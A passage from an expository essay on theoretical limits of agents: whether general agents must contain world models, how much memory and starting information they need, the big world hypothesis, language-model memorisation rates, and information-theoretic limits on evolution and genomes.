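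Nobody has to push the door to get this estimate. The investigator looks only at the first move, which the agent makes after seeing nothing but the current state. Whatever the agent knows about the door must therefore already be in its policy. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields all the transition probabilities. If p is one of them and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

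|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push takes two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing the required result) and the first move takes one, so 20 pushes require a depth of 41. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. If an agent with δ = 0.9 succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 1,001, its error is at most 0.071. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

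The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the regret bound.

### The experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length of training. Using deeper goals reduced the error in the recovered probabilities much more when the agents had trained for longer. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 lowered the average error from 0.17 to 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps.

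Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still shrank with 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This suggests that the result may hold under weaker assumptions. But the agents had learned an explicit model from their training data and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist, but it is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

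The theorem's conclusion fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses perfectly whenever it has to reach a goal with its next move, those choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Any choices it makes would also be perfect in a world where all actions work equally well, whether they always succeed or always fail.

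An agent that looks only one step ahead can still need a lot of memory. The quiz with 1,000 random answers takes only one step per question, yet a perfect score requires 1,000 bits. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether the answers mattered, but the agent would still have to store them. An agent may need a large memory to hold a world model, or to hold a long list of unrelated best actions.

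### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the agent chooses at random, the investigator checks which first move is more probable. This works only if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that flipped a coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its first moves would give the investigator no information. Below 1/2, the error still shrinks with 1/√n, but the guarantee gets worse as δ approaches 1/2.

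Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that an agent's choices must still reveal the transition probabilities even if all states look identical and the agent never knows where it is. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the right state and take the right action. It only has to make the correct first move, which depends on the probability in question.

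Cifuentes notes that the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities. In a world where everything looks the same, for instance, no such goal would depend on them. A penalty for taking too long could also make the theorem false. The extension therefore seems to depend heavily on how one states the goals, and it doesn't show that every successful agent in a partly hidden world must model the hidden part.

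Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. In the door example, the original goal combines 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of results. He replaces it with a choice between two sequences, one in which the door opens r times in a row and one in which it stays shut s times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three straight failures (34%) to one success (30%), but it prefers one success to four straight failures (24%). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, since few would have to handle a goal with a million alternatives.

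### From a model to a floor on memory

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise cannot exceed its ability to learn how the world works. They do not express this in bits, but their theorem can be used to do so. In a simple example, every world has 20 states and 5 actions, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Each pair leads to one of two next states, which are the same in every world. The worlds differ only in the probability that a pair leads to the first of its two states, which can be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so there are 5^100 possible worlds. If an agent has δ = 0.1 for goals of depth 57 or more, the error in each probability estimated from its policy is below 0.1, so the same policy cannot satisfy the bound in two of these worlds. The agent therefore needs a different policy for each world, and specifying one of 5^100 policies takes about 232 bits.

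Deeper goals raise this minimum slowly. With 50 possible probabilities per pair instead of 5, the agent would need about 564 bits, but the goals would have to be 100 times as deep to require it to tell the probabilities apart. The number of independent facts matters more. In a world with 2,000 states, the agent would need 100 times the original 232 bits, or about 23,200.

An agent may need still more knowledge if it has to cope with changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024) to show that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For example, a person can predict that air pressure and the needle of a barometer will change together without knowing which one causes the other. But to predict what happens to the pressure after somebody glues the needle in place, the person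 needs to know that the pressure moves the needle.

But these floors depend on what the agent's goals are about. To recover the probability that a door opens, the investigator has to give the agent goals about the door. If all the agent's goals concern its position, and flickering lamps on the wall do not affect its movements, it can ignore the lamps. Ashby's law has the same restriction, since only disturbances that change the outcome count. The floor on memory therefore depends on demanded complexity.

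An accurate model can also be short. A huge grid, like the corridor with a million identical rooms, takes only a sentence or two to describe if a robot's actions have the same effects on every square. The 232 bits were necessary only because each of the 100 probabilities was independent of the others. Like Legg's theorem, the lower bound applies to agents that must be ready for every world in a large class, and most worlds in such a class are irregular. If the real world follows a few simple laws, the minimum for a general agent may be much lower than the world's number of states suggests.

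The information can even be outside the agent. If a correct map is visible from every state, a short policy that reads the map could pass all the investigator's tests. The theorem still holds, because the investigator can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but the agent reads them from the map and doesn't have to store them. This is close to what Brooks had in mind, although it works only if the agent can observe the relevant facts before it has to commit to a choice.

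It is also unclear how many capable agents satisfy the regret bound. Few tasks outside mathematics involve making a door open at most 6 times in 20 pushes, so an agent could be excellent at ordinary tasks and very bad at this one. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple goals would lead to the same conclusion, but have not identified which everyday abilities would be enough. For now, the theorem gives strong reason to think that an agent able to pursue almost any long-term goal must have an accurate model of whatever those goals involve, but weaker reason to think the same of an agent that is merely good at many things.

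## What a memory smaller than the world can still do

The lower bounds on memory so far apply to agents that must succeed perfectly or almost perfectly. An agent with less memory will fall short of that standard, but perhaps only slightly. Information theory gives the exact loss for the hardest case, in which the facts an agent needs have no pattern.

### Half the memory, most of the answers

In the quiz with 1,000 random answers, an agent with 500 bits gets 75% right on average by storing half the answers and guessing the rest. It can do better by allowing some errors across all the answers. For example, an agent with one bit for every three answers could store one and guess the other two, which gets 67% right on average. Or it could store whichever answer is more common among the three and give it for all three. This gets all three right when they agree, which happens a quarter of the time,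 and two right otherwise, for an average of 75%.

Longer blocks work even better. The mathematician Richard Hamming found 16 strings of seven bits such that every other string of seven bits differs from one of them in a single place. An agent with 4 bits of memory for every seven answers can store which of the 16 is closest to the right answers and recite that string, which gets 87.5% right. Storing four answers and guessing the other three gets 79%.

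Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives the limit for very long blocks. An agent with R bits per answer can distinguish 2^(nR) states of memory, so it can recite at most 2^(nR) different sheets of n answers. If the agent may get a share D of the answers wrong, each sheet it can recite is good enough for about 2^(nH(D)) of the 2^n possible answer sheets. Here H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. To cover all the possibilities, the agent needs

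R ≥ 1 − H(D)

If the agent has half a bit of memory per answer, H(D) must be at least 0.5, so the error rate D is at least 0.11. The agent can therefore get at most about 89% of the answers right. Shannon proved that it can get arbitrarily close to this limit by encoding the answers together in long enough blocks.

| Storage, as a share of the random answers | Store some, guess the rest | Best possible |
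|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 56% |
| 10% | 55% | 68% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first bits of memory improve accuracy the most. Storage for a tenth of the answers raises it by up to 18 percentage points, while the last quarter of the storage adds only about 4.

The quiz is also unusually hard, because every question comes up equally often. In ordinary text, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. If the questions followed this rule, the 500 most common ones would make up 91% of those asked, and an agent that stored only their answers and guessed the rest would score 95%.

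A shortage of memory therefore usually lowers performance gradually, but there are two exceptions. If the quiz rewards only a perfect score, an agent with 500 bits of memory has at most a 2^(−500) chance of any reward. Small error rates can also make failure nearly certain on long tasks. If a task requires 100 correct answers in a row and the errors are independent, an agent that is right 89% of the time succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts.

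Good compression also takes computing time. An agent with 500 bits could not search through 2^500 sheets for the closest one, so it would have to use codes with more structure, such as Hamming's, and accept slightly more errors.

### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think that most agents will always have too little memory. Their big world hypothesis (2024) holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Javed had already presented the idea in a talk at the University of Alberta. According to a summary of the talk, Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed also argued that algorithms that work well in networks with more parameters than they need can fail in these conditions, and he recommended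 algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning.

In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents, and what goes on in their minds matters. An agent must therefore rely on severe approximations and keep revising them to suit the part of the world it is currently in.

The quiz illustrates how much this revision might help. Suppose the 1,000 questions form ten chapters of 100, and the quiz stays in one chapter until each question has come up 20 times. With only 100 bits of memory, the agent can get at most 68% right if it settles on fixed answers. If it instead keeps one bit for each position in a chapter and overwrites that bit with the latest answer, it would guess each question the first time and get it right the other 19 times, for a score of 97.5%.

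The answers in this quiz never change, but they would seem to change to an agent that knows only a question's position in the chapter. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that the real world also appears complex and changeable to an agent with limited capacity. But the benefit of overwriting depends on the order of events. If questions from all ten chapters came up at random, each stored bit would usually belong to the wrong chapter, and the agent would get only 55% right.

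In that paper, Saurabh Kumar and colleagues wanted small simulated environments that pose the same problem as the real world. A finite capacity should always hold the agent back, and an agent that stops learning should do worse than it could. The quiz in chapters does not qualify, because an agent with 1,000 bits could learn every answer and then stop.

Whether a world is big also depends on the agent. In *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a person has M states of memory for tracking which of N possible states the world is in. A world is small if N/M is small. As M falls, the person distinguishes less finely between likely and unlikely states, and certain biases in learning become more prominent. The coin bets in the previous section required 101 memory states, one for each possible number of heads. An agent with only ten would have to group neighbouring numbers together. An agent that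 could store a real number with perfect precision would have unlimited memory and could reason without these biases.

### Might the solutions be simple?

The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can represent in full. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases one version of this view on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. The more tasks a model must solve, the fewer functions can solve them all. If the remaining functions approach the one that generates reality, an agent trained in a learned simulator could work in the real world without further training.

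According to the same work, Javed and Sutton answer that the world becomes more complex as more computing power becomes available for simulating it. This makes sense if other agents use the new computers. For example, a trading program with twice the memory gains little if its competitors have doubled theirs too.

The size of the world cannot settle this disagreement, because an agent has to capture only the demanded complexity. Sutton's argument from other minds is convincing for negotiation or trading, where other people's thoughts affect the agent's reward, but it has little force for an agent that stacks boxes in an empty warehouse. Each hypothesis could be true of different problems. Larger networks have generally performed better, as one would expect in a big world, but they may also be easier to train, so their success is only weak evidence that the best solutions are too large to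 represent.

Sutton goes further in the interview and calls training on synthetic data a big mistake. He reasons that data generated by a little program can only describe a small world. This does not follow in general, as AlphaZero's short rules and large trained models show. His point about the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors is stronger, since an agent cannot learn facts from a simulator that does not contain them. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators against the real world. Javed accepts the use of simulators but wants agents to build and correct their own.

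### Agents inside the world they model

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the agent and the environment are separate machines, so the agent can always be given more memory than a finite environment has. But real agents are part of their environment. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that such an agent cannot hold an exact model of the world. The model would have to describe the agent in every detail, and that description alone would be as big as the whole agent.

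The agent therefore cannot consider the true world as a hypothesis, which weakens some of the guarantees for ideal learners. For example, Solomonoff induction makes at most K mistakes only because one of its hypotheses generates the sequence exactly. But the argument rules out only complete models. An agent can contain its own source code, since programs that print their own code exist, and it may not need to know more about itself than that.

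Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express this situation mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Kumar and colleagues had explicitly limited how much information an agent can hold. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such a limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases and rules out the benefits of a larger agent. In their version, an agent can be any finite size but has to fit inside an infinite environment.

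The environment is universal, meaning it can run any program, and local, meaning each small part changes according to the same rule and depends only on its surroundings. Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, has both properties. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Researchers have shown that patterns in this grid can act as a general-purpose computer, so a pattern could also run a learning agent.

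The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite set of cells. Some cells hold its latest observation, some its action, and the rest its internal state, which includes everything it has learned. Fixed rules determine its next action and internal state. The paper proves that if the agent's input cells are exactly the ones that can influence its internal state over some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to the usual model of an agent interacting with a partly hidden environment. This partly answers Weinbaum and Veitas's objection that the usual model assumes a clean boundary, but only for agents that satisfy the condition.

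One of the paper's propositions is that the size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. For example, an automaton with ten black-or-white cells has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself for ever. The same is true of larger agents over longer periods. But the sequences an agent cannot produce may be useless, so the proposition does not imply a limit on reward.

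### A score for agents that keep changing

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a goal for which more capacity always helps. They call it interactivity:

I_T = K(future) − K(future | past)

The future is the agent's next T observations and actions, and the past is all its earlier ones. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future given the past. Interactivity is thus the amount of complexity in the agent's future behaviour that its past makes predictable.

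An agent that always does the same thing scores almost zero, because its future is easy to describe even without its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores almost zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But an agent that replays a stored block of 1,000 random bits scores nearly 1,000, because its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but hardly any once the block has appeared in its past.

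The paper's first theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the maximum interactivity in the long run, and both depend on capacity. The replaying agent suggests why, since it needs about 1,000 bits of memory to repeat 1,000 random bits. But this agent scores highly without learning anything, which is a weakness in the definition. Lewandowski and colleagues propose, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation, and the example gives some reason to doubt it.

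K is not computable, so the second theorem uses a version of the score that replaces it with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. The predictor forecasts a weighted sum of the agent's future observations and actions, with less weight on later ones. The score compares two versions of the predictor on the same stretch of behaviour, one with fixed parameters and one that updates its parameters at every step. The agent's interactivity is the total squared error of the fixed version minus that of the learning version. To score well, the agent has to behave in ways it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict. Replaying a familiar block no longer adds to the score, because further updates don't improve a predictor that already knows the block.

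According to the theorem, finite capacity limits an agent that maximises this score, and if the agent stops learning, it does worse than it could. Kumar and colleagues set these two conditions for a big world simulator. The part about learning is true almost by definition, because if the predictor stops changing, its two versions make identical errors and the score is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents with ordinary goals, such as winning games or earning money, must keep learning.

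Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on a task with no external environment. The agent observed only its own actions, so it completely controlled its experience. A linear function made the predictions, and a deep neural network chose the actions. Some of these networks were purely linear, while others used ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and let a network represent curved or kinked functions. Extra layers change how a linear network learns, but they don't let it represent any new functions.

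The ReLU networks failed to sustain interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks succeeded by producing a wave that kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could predict a short stretch of the wave, but only one that kept learning could predict all of it. Adding width to the linear networks raised their interactivity slightly, and adding depth raised it a lot.

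Surprisingly, the networks able to represent more functions did worse. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect a loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn, and note that earlier work found that linear methods avoid it. Extra layers helped the linear networks even though they added no new functions, apparently because a deeper network can change its linear function more quickly. The linear predictor may also have favoured linear networks. The experiment is therefore evidence about how networks learn rather than how much they can store. Since the task had no outside world, it also could not test whether the complexity of an environment limits an agent. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the experiment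 did not test this.

### How many bits a neural network holds

A network can store at most as many bits as its parameters occupy on a computer, and training does not use all of them. To measure the actual capacity, researchers train networks on data with a known amount of random information and check how much the networks retain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained language models on facts about invented people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

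John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings and a different measure, and estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits hardly increased this amount. At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion random bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, although its parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The quiz's 1,000 answers would take fewer than 300 parameters, if the rate also held for such a tiny network.

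Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised particular texts until they reached their capacity. When given more data than they could hold, they memorised less of each text and began to generalise. A shortage of memory can therefore push a learner towards general rules if the data contain any. Random strings have no rules to learn, so the learner forgets or makes errors.

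### Can a brain tell five-word sentences apart?

In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) used Ashby's law of requisite variety to try to show that ordinary learning systems could never have enough memory for human life. He estimates the brain's capacity at 4.6 × 10^14 bits, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 4.6 bits per synapse. He converts this into about 2.4 × 10^15 states.

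Nikolić then counts the sentences that a speaker who knows 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives can form. There are 8,250 × 3,000 × 8,250, or about 2 × 10^11, sentences consisting of a noun, a verb and another noun. Adding an adjective before each noun raises the number to about 2 × 10^18. This is far more than 2.4 × 10^15, so he infers that the brain he has described could not tell most pairs of five-word sentences apart. People can, so he concludes that the brain must have an additional level of organisation.

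Nikolić's figure undercounts the states because it adds the states of separate synapses instead of multiplying them. A synapse that stores 4.6 bits has 2^4.6, or about 24, distinguishable states, and Nikolić's figure is 24 times the number of synapses. But synapses can vary independently, so two of them have 24 × 24 = 576 joint states rather than 48. All 10^14 have 2^(4.6 × 10^14), a number with more than 100 trillion digits. To tell 2 × 10^18 sentences apart, a memory needs only log₂(2 × 10^18), or about 61 bits, which 14 such synapses could hold.

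The same mistake affects his other figures. He estimates that recognising a scene with four objects in all their possible appearances could require 10^64 combinations, but a memory of 213 bits has that many states. He also calculates that a brain with 10^22 states would weigh 15 million kilograms without the extra level, because he assumes that the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of synapses. Six more synapses would be enough to increase the number of states from 10^15 to 10^22. He uses the correct rule for the extra level, multiplying its 10^12 states by the 10^10 states of the level above. If he had multiplied the states of the synapses too, he would not have needed the extra level.

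Nikolić describes memory as a set of templates against which the brain compares its input. The argument would be stronger if the brain needed a separate template for every sentence, because the number of templates would then matter more than the number of states. If each of the 2 × 10^18 sentences required its own yes-or-no response, and the responses had no pattern, a complete table would take 2 × 10^18 bits, more than 4,000 times the brain's estimated capacity. This is a huge version of the random quiz, and by the rate-distortion formula even a perfectly efficient brain would get only about 51% of the responses right.

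Language differs from this quiz because a listener can understand a sentence without having stored it. The sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. Even if each of the 15,000 words in Nikolić's example vocabulary took a million bits to represent, the vocabulary would need only 15 billion bits, about one thirty-thousandth of his estimate for the brain. The rules for combining words would need additional memory, but their number does not grow with the number of sentences.

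Nobody could learn the table of responses either. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that an agent can learn what follows an observation only if the observation recurs, and that exact repeats are extremely rare in rich sensory data. By the formula Li uses, someone who heard a random five-word sentence every second for 80 years could expect fewer than two repeats. But they would hear each noun about once every 70 minutes, so they could learn the words even though almost every sentence would be new.

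Li also argues that limited memory and energy force an agent to represent the world in discrete symbols, which would make language and logic unavoidable. That conclusion depends on a limit that Li postulates, and the problem of repeats doesn't require symbols. An agent can also group its observations by reducing each one to a few approximate measurements, such as position and speed.

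## What a learner must know at the start, and the cost of finding it by evolution

An agent with unlimited memory still has to start with some program, and that program affects what the agent can learn efficiently. Raj (2012) argues in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* that this starting information sets the limit on learning. His agents can use unlimited blank memory, but they learn efficiently only what their starting information prepares them for. He thinks they can get past that limit only through a slow evolutionary search or improbable luck.

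### Three hypotheses about starting information

Raj defines a goal as a pair of environment states, one to start from and one to reach. An agent can achieve a set of goals effectively if its median cost for each goal stays within a target. It can learn the set efficiently if the median cost of the exploration it needs stays within another target. These costs may include time and energy, but not memory or the number of computing steps.

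The description complexity of a set of goals is the size in bits of the smallest agent that can achieve them effectively from the start. The critical agent size is the size of the smallest agent that can learn them efficiently. To learn efficiently, an agent needs what Raj calls microconcepts, pieces of information specific to those goals. For example, a robot might learn to stack boxes much faster if its program already divided the world into solid objects.

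Raj proposes three principles:

- For any set of goals short of all the achievable ones, adding some further goals raises the description complexity. In an environment of unbounded complexity, no finite agent can start out able to achieve everything.
- An agent that lacks some of the microconcepts for a set of goals cannot learn the set efficiently. It must first find them by evolutionary change, meaning changes whose benefit nobody can calculate before trying them.
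- Adding goals never lowers the critical agent size, and raises it if the new goals require new microconcepts.

These are hypotheses that Raj does not prove. He leaves open whether they follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The first principle is too strong as worded. In the corridor with a million identical rooms, an agent that can make all but one of the journeys can also make the last, so adding that journey takes no new bits. The principle is more plausible for a world full of unrelated facts.

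The second depends on feedback. It holds for the all-or-nothing quiz, where an agent must start with the 1,000 answers or guess the whole sheet. But if the agent sees the right answer after each reply, a short program with blank memory can learn all 1,000 in one pass.

### The cost of an evolutionary search

Raj estimates what it would cost evolution to find a learner of C bits, starting with no information about the environment. He assumes that each improvement requires R new bits that must be right together. Evolution tries all 2^R combinations in each generation, keeps the best agent and builds on it, so the search takes C/R generations. The cost of testing an agent grows with its size, at k per bit. In generation i the agents have R × i bits, so testing all of them costs 2^R × k × R × i. Adding up the generations, with only half the cost of the last one, gives

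cost = ½ × 2^R × k × C² / R

In his example, C is 400 million bits, within the 200 to 800 million he cites for the useful information in the human genome. Testing a finished learner takes 25 years, so k is about 6 × 10^(−8) years per bit. A billion agents can live at once, so R is 30, because 2^30 is about a billion. The total is about 1.7 × 10^17 years of agents' lives, or 170 million years with a billion agents in parallel. Multiplying about 13 million generations by an average test time of 12.5 years gives nearly the same answer.

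Changing only R gives very different results.

| R | Total cost in agent-years | Elapsed time with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10^11 | 500 million years |
| 20 | 3 × 10^14 | 250 million years |
| 30 | 2 × 10^17 | 170 million years |
| 40 | 1 × 10^20 | 140 billion years |
| 50 | 1 × 10^23 | 110 trillion years |

Above 30 bits, each extra bit nearly doubles the search time. Below 30, the search needs less total computation but takes longer, because each generation adds fewer bits and most of the billion agents have nothing to test. This slowdown is specific to the search procedure, since a better one would use the idle agents to test several changes at once.

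Nobody knows what R is for real learners, or whether a single value would apply to the whole search. For the quiz, R is 1,000 if only a perfect sheet earns a reward, and 1 if the learner is told the number of correct answers. The formula also assumes that the R bits to set are already known. Raj describes the landscape more loosely, saying only that changing at most R bits of the current agent can always produce a fitter one. If those could be any 30 of 400 million bits, there would be more than 10^225 sets of positions to try, and his estimate would be far too low. A smoother landscape, however, would make it far too high.

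The value of C is just as uncertain. Raj notes that the smallest algorithm with a human's learning ability could differ greatly in size from the useful part of the genome. If that algorithm were only 4 million bits long and still took 25 years to test, his figure of 170 million years would fall to 1.7 million.

### Does a general learner need to know much?

No-free-lunch theorems seem to support the second principle. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives one such theorem for classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If all possible labellings are equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error rate on the unseen items, which is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten. In the random quiz, somebody who has seen 999 answers still knows nothing about the last one.

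But this assumption also implies that after 1,000 years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. If simple labellings are more likely, as they are under Solomonoff's weights, some algorithm can do better than chance. The proof guarantees only a small advantage, and only after the algorithm has seen all but a fixed number of the labels. A learner that does better than chance must therefore favour some problems over others, but a general preference for simple explanations may take very few bits to state.

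In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that requires only a way to check a proposed solution. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share of about 2^(−l) of the computing time. If a program of l bits can find and check a solution in t steps, the search will finish within about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l does not depend on the problem's size, so Levin's method is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor.

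This constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program. For a 400-million-bit program, it has about 120 million digits. Suitable starting information reduces the constant. If a learner already has subroutines that shorten the required program from 100 bits to 20, the search becomes about 10^24 times faster. Such subroutines closely resemble microconcepts.

Raj accepts that a general learner can exist if it is allowed to be inefficient, so Levin's search does not refute him. But Raj's definition of efficiency has a different problem, which is that it leaves out computing steps. An agent could search in its own memory through an enormous number of possible explanations for what it has already seen, and none of that search would count against its efficiency.

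For prediction, such an agent would need little starting information. A short program can carry out a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only explanations that run within a set time, and it makes at most one mistake per bit of the shortest such explanation. So the second principle seems false for predicting worlds with short laws, unless computing time counts against the agent. The principle is more likely to hold for goals that an agent can reach only by trying one combination after another, as in the all-or-nothing quiz.

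### How fast selection can write into a genome

Picking the best of 2^30 agents provides at most 30 bits, which is the amount the formula adds in each generation. Biologists have studied the same limit for natural selection since 1961, when the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a measure of the information a population gains when an allele (one variant of a gene) spreads to all its members. If the allele starts at a share p of the population, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits.

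Suppose a population doubles in each generation and only the better half survives to reproduce. An allele's share can then at most double, so an allele carried by one individual in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to take over. The population gains 10 bits from this takeover, at most one per generation. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura found that this gain equals J. B. S. Haldane's "cost of natural selection", the number of selective deaths needed to establish an allele, regardless of how strong selection is. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises Kimura's measure, partly because it can count more than one bit when a single allele takes over.

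Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He counts only information that has visible effects on the body or behaviour. For example, a species with half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed members gains one bit if all of its members come to have blue eyes. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three for sixteen. Worden argues that sexual reproduction does not raise the limit, although he admits that his mathematics was not rigorous.

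The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the population reproduces. The population gains about one bit per generation without recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes), and on the order of √G bits with it. For a genome of 10^8 random bits, the standard deviation of fitness is 5,000, and the fitter half averages about 4,000 more good bits than the whole population. Their children inherit this advantage, and recombination produces new variation for the next generation.

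Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because it adds up the effects of separate bits. How well a protein folds is not proportional to the number of correct letters in its gene, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. He concludes that fitness is more like a product than a sum. But that alone does not change MacKay's result, because keeping the better half depends only on how individuals rank, and ranking them by a product of positive factors gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The objection matters for genes where one error is fatal, or where a change helps only in combination with others. For traits that depend on thousands of genes with small effects, MacKay's assumption is much more reasonable.

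Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes compared with chance. The maximum gain per generation is

k × N × C

These letters have new meanings here. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. If only the better half reproduces, C is 1 bit. The older limit was C, so the new one is about N times as high.

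A population can approach the new limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection makes an allele spread quickly, but much of its cost goes into changing how the population reaches the outcome rather than the outcome itself. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one new allele reproduce, the gain is only one bit per unit of cost.

MacKay's count of good bits also differs from this measure. In the example with 10^8 random bits, 4,000 extra good ones raise each bit's probability of being good by only 0.00004, which amounts to about half a bit of information over the whole genome. But the information grows with the square of the shift in probability, so if the population keeps improving at a similar rate, it gains an average of a few hundred bits per generation over the first thousand generations. MacKay's model therefore still exceeds the one-bit limit by a wide margin,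 although not at first.

Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of 0.03 bits could gain about 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, this would add up to a tenth of the human genome. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

At that rate, evolution could accumulate 400 million bits in about 670,000 generations. With an average test of 12.5 years, this would take about 8 million years and 10,000 agents, instead of 170 million years and a billion agents. Raj assumed asexual evolution for simplicity and asked what other methods might require. The calculation shows how much the answer could change, but it gives a maximum speed, not an estimate. Recombination would help much less if useful changes came in blocks of 30 that are worthless separately, since mixing two genomes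 can also break up such a block.

### What fits into a genome

Selection must also protect information from mutation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* describes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who assumed about one bit of selection per generation and a mutation rate of 10^(−8) per DNA base. He concluded that mammals could maintain at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 200 million bits (25 megabytes). This is half the figure in the 170-million-year example.

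This limit also appears too strict in general. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, recombination and weak selection. The population maintained 88 bits of information at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation, although each gene held less than a tenth of a bit. They suggest that in large populations, genome length may limit information more tightly than the cost of maintaining it.

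The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A list of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much space. Nikolić's figures give 10^14 connections among 100 billion neurons, and naming the target of each takes about 37 bits, for a total of nearly 4 × 10^15 bits.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this gap the genomic bottleneck in 2019. The genome cannot list the connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. Zador argues that such rules give animals much of their innate ability, which lets many function soon after birth. The rest of the wiring must come from experience or chance.

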